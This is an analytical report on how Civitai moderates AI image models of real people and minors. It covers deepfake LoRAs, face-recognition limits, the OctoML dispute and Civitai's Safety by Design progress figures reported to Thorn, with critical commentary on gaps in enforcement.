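Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The outlet found nothing in the company's content policy that explicitly forbade models of real people, although Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published without the consent of those represented. When journalists sent the company a list of such models, it removed some but left up others and the accounts of prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent the company a letter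 about deepfakes, citing a review of nearly 500 image tools that people can run on Hugging Face's site. Only 3% of the tools showed signs of checking their output. These tools are a separate problem from the models Civitai deleted, but the review suggests that those models had moved to a site with less supervision.

Civitai's clean-up was incomplete. In an early 2026 paper, Ghosh and colleagues write that both SFW and mature deepfakes still appeared to be on the site. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn authorities stepping in*, MIT Technology Review also found that old deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available. Many of those responses were presumably model files, since 86% of the deepfake requests involved LoRAs.

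Neither account includes a count of what was left, so it may be small compared with the 50,000 deletions. The leftovers are still hard to excuse, because Civitai could have found most of the old bounties just by searching for its own real-person notice. That notice was already on about 270 of the 323 requests when Ghosh and colleagues collected their data.

### Recognising people who are not famous

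Software such as Civitai's can detect real people by name or by face. A name filter compares the text with a list and misses any name not on it. 404 Media tested Civitai's first name filter, introduced in December 2023, and found that it blocked sexual prompts naming Taylor Swift or Miley Cyrus but allowed prompts naming other celebrities.

Face recognition has the same weakness. The software converts a face into a set of measurements and looks for a close match among reference pictures of named people. There are plenty of reference pictures of a film star but usually none of a former classmate or colleague, so the software finds no match. The picture then passes as one of the many invented people on Civitai, who are allowed. A moderator looking at the picture couldn't tell that the person is real either.

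In *Facial Recognition*, a request on Civitai's feedback board, a user asks for a tool that would let moderators add pictures of people missing from reference collections and search for matches. The user's example is a glamour model who retired in the 1990s, whom other users might recognise. The user also asks for a way for people to prove who they are and refuse any use of their likeness.

This would help people who know about Civitai and are willing to give it their photographs. It would help less if someone's former partner has secretly made a model of her, because she may never learn of it and would have to trust the site with her photographs to be protected. A larger reference collection would also produce more false matches with strangers who look alike. For private individuals, then, the ban depends largely on someone noticing and reporting the model. The removal requests under the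 first rule worked the same way, except that anyone who reports a model can now cite a rule against it.

Civitai has a better chance of keeping out models that it has already deleted. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included each file's hash. Checking the hashes of new uploads against such a list would catch exact copies, whether the models depict celebrities or private people. Civitai has not announced that it does this.

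### Consent checks and paid commissions

When it announced the ban, Civitai said it was working with industry partners on standards for verifying consent, which might allow some models of real people to return. No such standard appears in its release notes for November 2026, a year and a half later.

In the week to 20 November 2026, Civitai launched Creator Services, which lets users hire an "eligible" creator for custom work, such as a LoRA. Civitai holds the buyer's Buzz and releases it to the creator 48 hours after the buyer accepts the delivery, according to the changelog reproduced by Releasebot. The entry doesn't explain what makes a creator eligible. It also doesn't mention any check on whether the finished LoRA depicts a real person, or any requirement to prove consent.

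The general ban presumably applies to these commissions too. Civitai says it currently charges no fee for moderation, so it probably reviews them in some way. Its usual checks would cover the text of a public listing and any images that the creator uploads or generates on the site. Civitai also checks the trigger word if the creator trains the LoRA on the site, but not if they train it at home. It is unclear from the changelog whether Civitai inspects the file before the buyer receives it.

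Bounties left a public record, which let Ghosh and colleagues count the requests for real people and see which ones lacked a notice. If buyers and creators arrange commissions in private, outsiders will have much less to examine. Some buyers will only want a LoRA of their own face, which the 2025 ban, as worded, also forbids.

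## Rules on depicting minors

Civitai's rules on minors depend on what an image shows and how old the person in it seems to be. Consent plays no part in these rules, though Civitai may one day let some models of real people return if it can verify those people's consent.

Since 9 October 2026, civitai.com's Terms have prohibited sexual content involving minors "in any style", according to the changelog that Releasebot reproduces. The ban therefore covers drawings and anime as well as realistic images. Civitai already kept explicit images off civitai.com, so the new wording matters most for suggestive pictures that might otherwise pass as PG-13. Civitai announced no matching change for civitai.red, but that doesn't mean the site allows such content. The Terms in force before the split already banned child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated material.

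The October revision also prohibits violence against minors on both sites, along with "a violent setting where harm to a minor is shown or implied". Ordinary play and minor accidental injuries, such as a scraped knee, are exempt. Civitai's summary applies the phrase "in any style" only to sexual content, so it is unclear whether the violence rule covers anime, where many heroes are teenagers who get hurt in fights. It is also unclear whether the rule covers serious accidents, which are neither violence nor minor injuries.

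The two new prohibitions are clearer but narrower than the line they replaced on civitai.com, which was about "dangerous, harmful or inappropriate situations". The old line could have covered a picture of a child smoking or standing on a window ledge, but neither of the new ones obviously does.

Civitai has also had a rule against realistic images of children, even non-sexual ones. According to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Civitai told Thorn, the child-protection nonprofit, that its Terms prohibited using or uploading models to make "photorealistic depictions of minors". That rule would prohibit even a realistic PG picture of a child at a family picnic. Civitai neither repeated nor withdrew the rule in its October 2026 changelog. If the child is real and identifiable, the 2025 ban on depicting real people also applies.

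Non-sexual drawings of children appear to be allowed. Civitai told Thorn that it had trouble separating innocent pictures of anime-style children from potentially exploitative ones, and that senior moderators decide the borderline cases. It did not describe the criteria they use.

Neither Civitai's answers to Thorn nor its October changelog includes a test for adults who look young, or for drawn characters whose creators give them an adult age. In practice, appearance probably matters most, because Civitai's software scans for signs of a minor and sends what it flags to a moderator. Software is not very good at estimating age. Metaphysic, a film-effects company that also reported to Thorn, said its age-estimation tools performed worse than its tools for detecting sexual content, which were about 95% accurate.

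### The OctoML affair

Civitai has to judge age because it chose to keep adult content. In December 2023, OctoML, the supplier behind its on-site generator, refused to accept that choice. On 5 December, 404 Media published an investigation based on leaked Slack chats and other internal material. According to OctoML executives, some images the company made for Civitai's users "could be categorized as child pornography". The reporters also saw several prompts from users trying to make such images. Their follow-up article doesn't estimate how many images there were.

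The same day, Civitai began blocking sexual prompts that named celebrities and added an embedding meant to prevent sexual images of minors. Civitai applied the embedding automatically whenever it detected a mature theme in a prompt, and claimed only that the embedding worked "as much as possible within the current parameters of the technology".

By that evening, the embedding's page showed that Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images. That is high for one day, since users posted only about 660,000 images in the whole month, though they generate many more than they post. Civitai may have started using the embedding before publishing the page.

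Later that week, OctoML introduced its own filter, which blocked sexual images of adults as well and so did not need to determine anyone's age. A Civitai community manager predicted that it would block harmless pictures too. OctoML then ended the partnership, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI".

### The Safety by Design commitments

Four months later, Civitai signed a set of child-safety principles written by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with responsible technology. Other signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The nine commitments cover developing, releasing and maintaining models. Civitai said that many were "already in place" and promised to report its progress every three months.

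Several of the commitments concern companies that host other people's models. Civitai agreed to:

- host third-party models in a way that "minimizes" the hosting of any that generate AI-made CSAM
- have clear rules against models that produce such material
- try to provide a child-safety section on model pages, describing what the developer did to prevent misuse
- remove models built to produce such material, and services that "nudify" children, from its site and search results

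"Minimizes" is vague, and the principles set no numerical target. They cover what a model can produce as well as what its maker intended because, according to Thorn, a model can combine things it learned separately and so may be able to produce abusive images even if nobody trained it on any.

### What Civitai told Thorn

Thorn surveyed each company, sometimes following up with an interview, and compared the answers with the commitments. It did not independently verify the answers. Its findings about what Civitai had failed to do are therefore stronger evidence than its findings of progress, since a company has little reason to invent its own shortcomings.

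The only figure Civitai could provide for the first round, in July 2024, was the 72 reports it had sent in the first half of the year to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such cases. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) found no gaps in one of the nine commitments, some progress on four and none on two. The other two, on training data and on testing models during development, were marked not applicable because Civitai said it didn't develop models.

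That exemption looks too generous. Civitai was already training LoRAs from pictures its users uploaded. When Invoke, another image-generation company, offered a similar service, Thorn told it to check customers' training pictures for CSAM.

Civitai had made no further progress by the second round because "other work had taken priority", but it supplied more figures, which appear in Portnoff's second *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024). Later rounds updated these figures. The totals below run from April 2024, when Civitai joined.

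| | By October 2024 | By January 2025 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts detected | over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Warnings shown to users | over 120,000 | 1,262,555 | 1,691,460 |
| AI-generated CSAM confirmed | over 100 | 178 | 191 |
| User reports about models | over 2,000 models | 11,048 reports | 13,156 reports |

In both January and April 2025, Civitai reported exactly five times as many warnings as violating prompts. It explained that it shows warnings early, before it has established what a user intends. That would explain why there were more warnings than violating prompts, but not why the ratio was exactly five in both months, so Civitai probably calculated the number of warnings instead of counting them.

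Civitai also reported the same number of confirmed AI-generated images, 178, for its own generator and for the whole site. Either moderators had confirmed none among the millions of images that people made elsewhere and uploaded, or Civitai reported one total twice. The second seems more likely, because Civitai couldn't separate its NCMEC reports by source in the first round.

By January 2025, Civitai had confirmed about one abusive image for every 1,400 violating prompts it detected. Between January and April it detected another 85,781 such prompts and confirmed 13 more images. These totals might mean either that Civitai was stopping most attempts before they produced an image or that it was missing images.

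They also can't be compared with other companies' totals. Invoke reported all 3,302 of its violating prompts to NCMEC. That was 17 times as many reports of AI-generated material as Civitai made, even though Civitai had about 100 times as many prompts. Civitai said it sent a report only when a moderator had confirmed an abusive image. It warned users whose prompts it blocked and suspended the accounts of those who kept trying.

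The third round brought the most progress. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) reports that Civitai had begun scanning the generator's output for minors and explicit content, more than a year after the OctoML affair. Civitai introduced vision-language scanning later, in March 2025. It said its own detectors were 75% to 80% accurate.

That figure is hard to interpret when violations are so rare. Civitai said the violating prompts made up 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests in roughly nine months, or more than 3 million a day. If the detectors had wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless results, moderators would have had to review over 600,000 a day. The figure presumably comes from a test with a much higher proportion of abusive images. Civitai didn't report how many abusive images its detectors missed.

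Civitai had also banned 17,436 accounts by January 2025, although this total covers various kinds of violation. Its earlier rule on nudifying tools applied only to those advertised for use on real people, and Portnoff had objected that people could use such tools on children however they were advertised. The new rule prohibited all nudifying tools. Moderators enforced it by periodically searching titles and descriptions, and had removed four tools by January.

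Civitai was also not yet comparing uploads with NCMEC's list of known abuse images, for which it had been seeking a software licence from Microsoft since the first round. It showed no warning to people who searched the site for abusive models. Civitai may have started comparing uploads with the list since then, because by November 2025 it listed Thorn's detection tools among its checks. In the April 2025 round, it reported that all images and videos from its generator carried metadata about their origin, but Thorn pointed out that people can strip metadata from a file.

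### Models that could produce such material

The largest gap concerned the models that people download. In its first report, Thorn singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older release behind many of Civitai's checkpoints. It cited *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023), by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, as evidence that the model can generate CSAM. A second Stanford report from the same year, by Thiel alone, found that the model's training data had included real abuse images. By January 2025, Portnoff was saying that models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 could also generate CSAM.

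By that date Civitai had removed 198 models because they could produce abusive material, and had restored 15 of them with safeguards. In a separate answer, it said it had removed 183 models optimised to produce it. The two groups may overlap, since in October 2024 Civitai had estimated 5 to 10 a month for each. It had also blocked over 400 attempts to upload such models by October.

Even if the groups don't overlap, the removals come to less than 0.2% of the roughly 231,000 models that Wagner and Cetinic counted. The other models weren't necessarily safe. Civitai didn't test models before hosting them or systematically check the ones it already hosted, so it mostly removed those that users had reported. Its automated review looked for minors in a model's text and sample images.

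Civitai requires anyone who reports a model to show that the model produced the offending image. This protects creators from false accusations. But Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create CSAM, even to test a safety system. An American user therefore can't lawfully test a suspect model for proof, and can report only images that someone else has already made.

Civitai's main technical remedy is a small add-on, similar to a LoRA, that suppresses a concept. Civitai applied these add-ons in its own generator and made some models available only there. In January 2025 it was still trying to extend the add-ons to downloadable models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thorn wanted Civitai to build the safeguards into those models where necessary or, in the words of the first report, remove them from access.

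Applied strictly, that demand would affect a large share of the site's older models, most of which people use for other things. Civitai can reasonably object to deleting them all over what a few users might do. Hosting new models without testing any of them is harder to justify. Civitai said it lacked automated tools and hardware, but it could have started with the most downloaded models. In 2024 it hoped to have a trial testing system running by the end of the year, and in early 2025 it again expected one "later this year".

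Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the programme's first year, reports that model-sharing sites still fail to evaluate models consistently before hosting them, though it doesn't name Civitai. When Civitai described its checks in detail a month later, it didn't mention testing uploaded models. Legal limits make such testing difficult, and Thorn has called for partnerships between companies and public bodies so that it can be done lawfully.

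Asking creators what they did to prevent misuse would take far fewer resources. Civitai had not added the child-safety section to its model pages by January 2025, partly because it worried that the answers might guide abusers to models without safeguards. Portnoff suggested using the answers to decide which models to host, which wouldn't require making the answers public. Civitai already asks for a similar declaration from creators who train on MiniMax H3, a commercial model with its own licence. Since October 2026, they have had to confirm, before publishing the result, that they had the right to train and share it.
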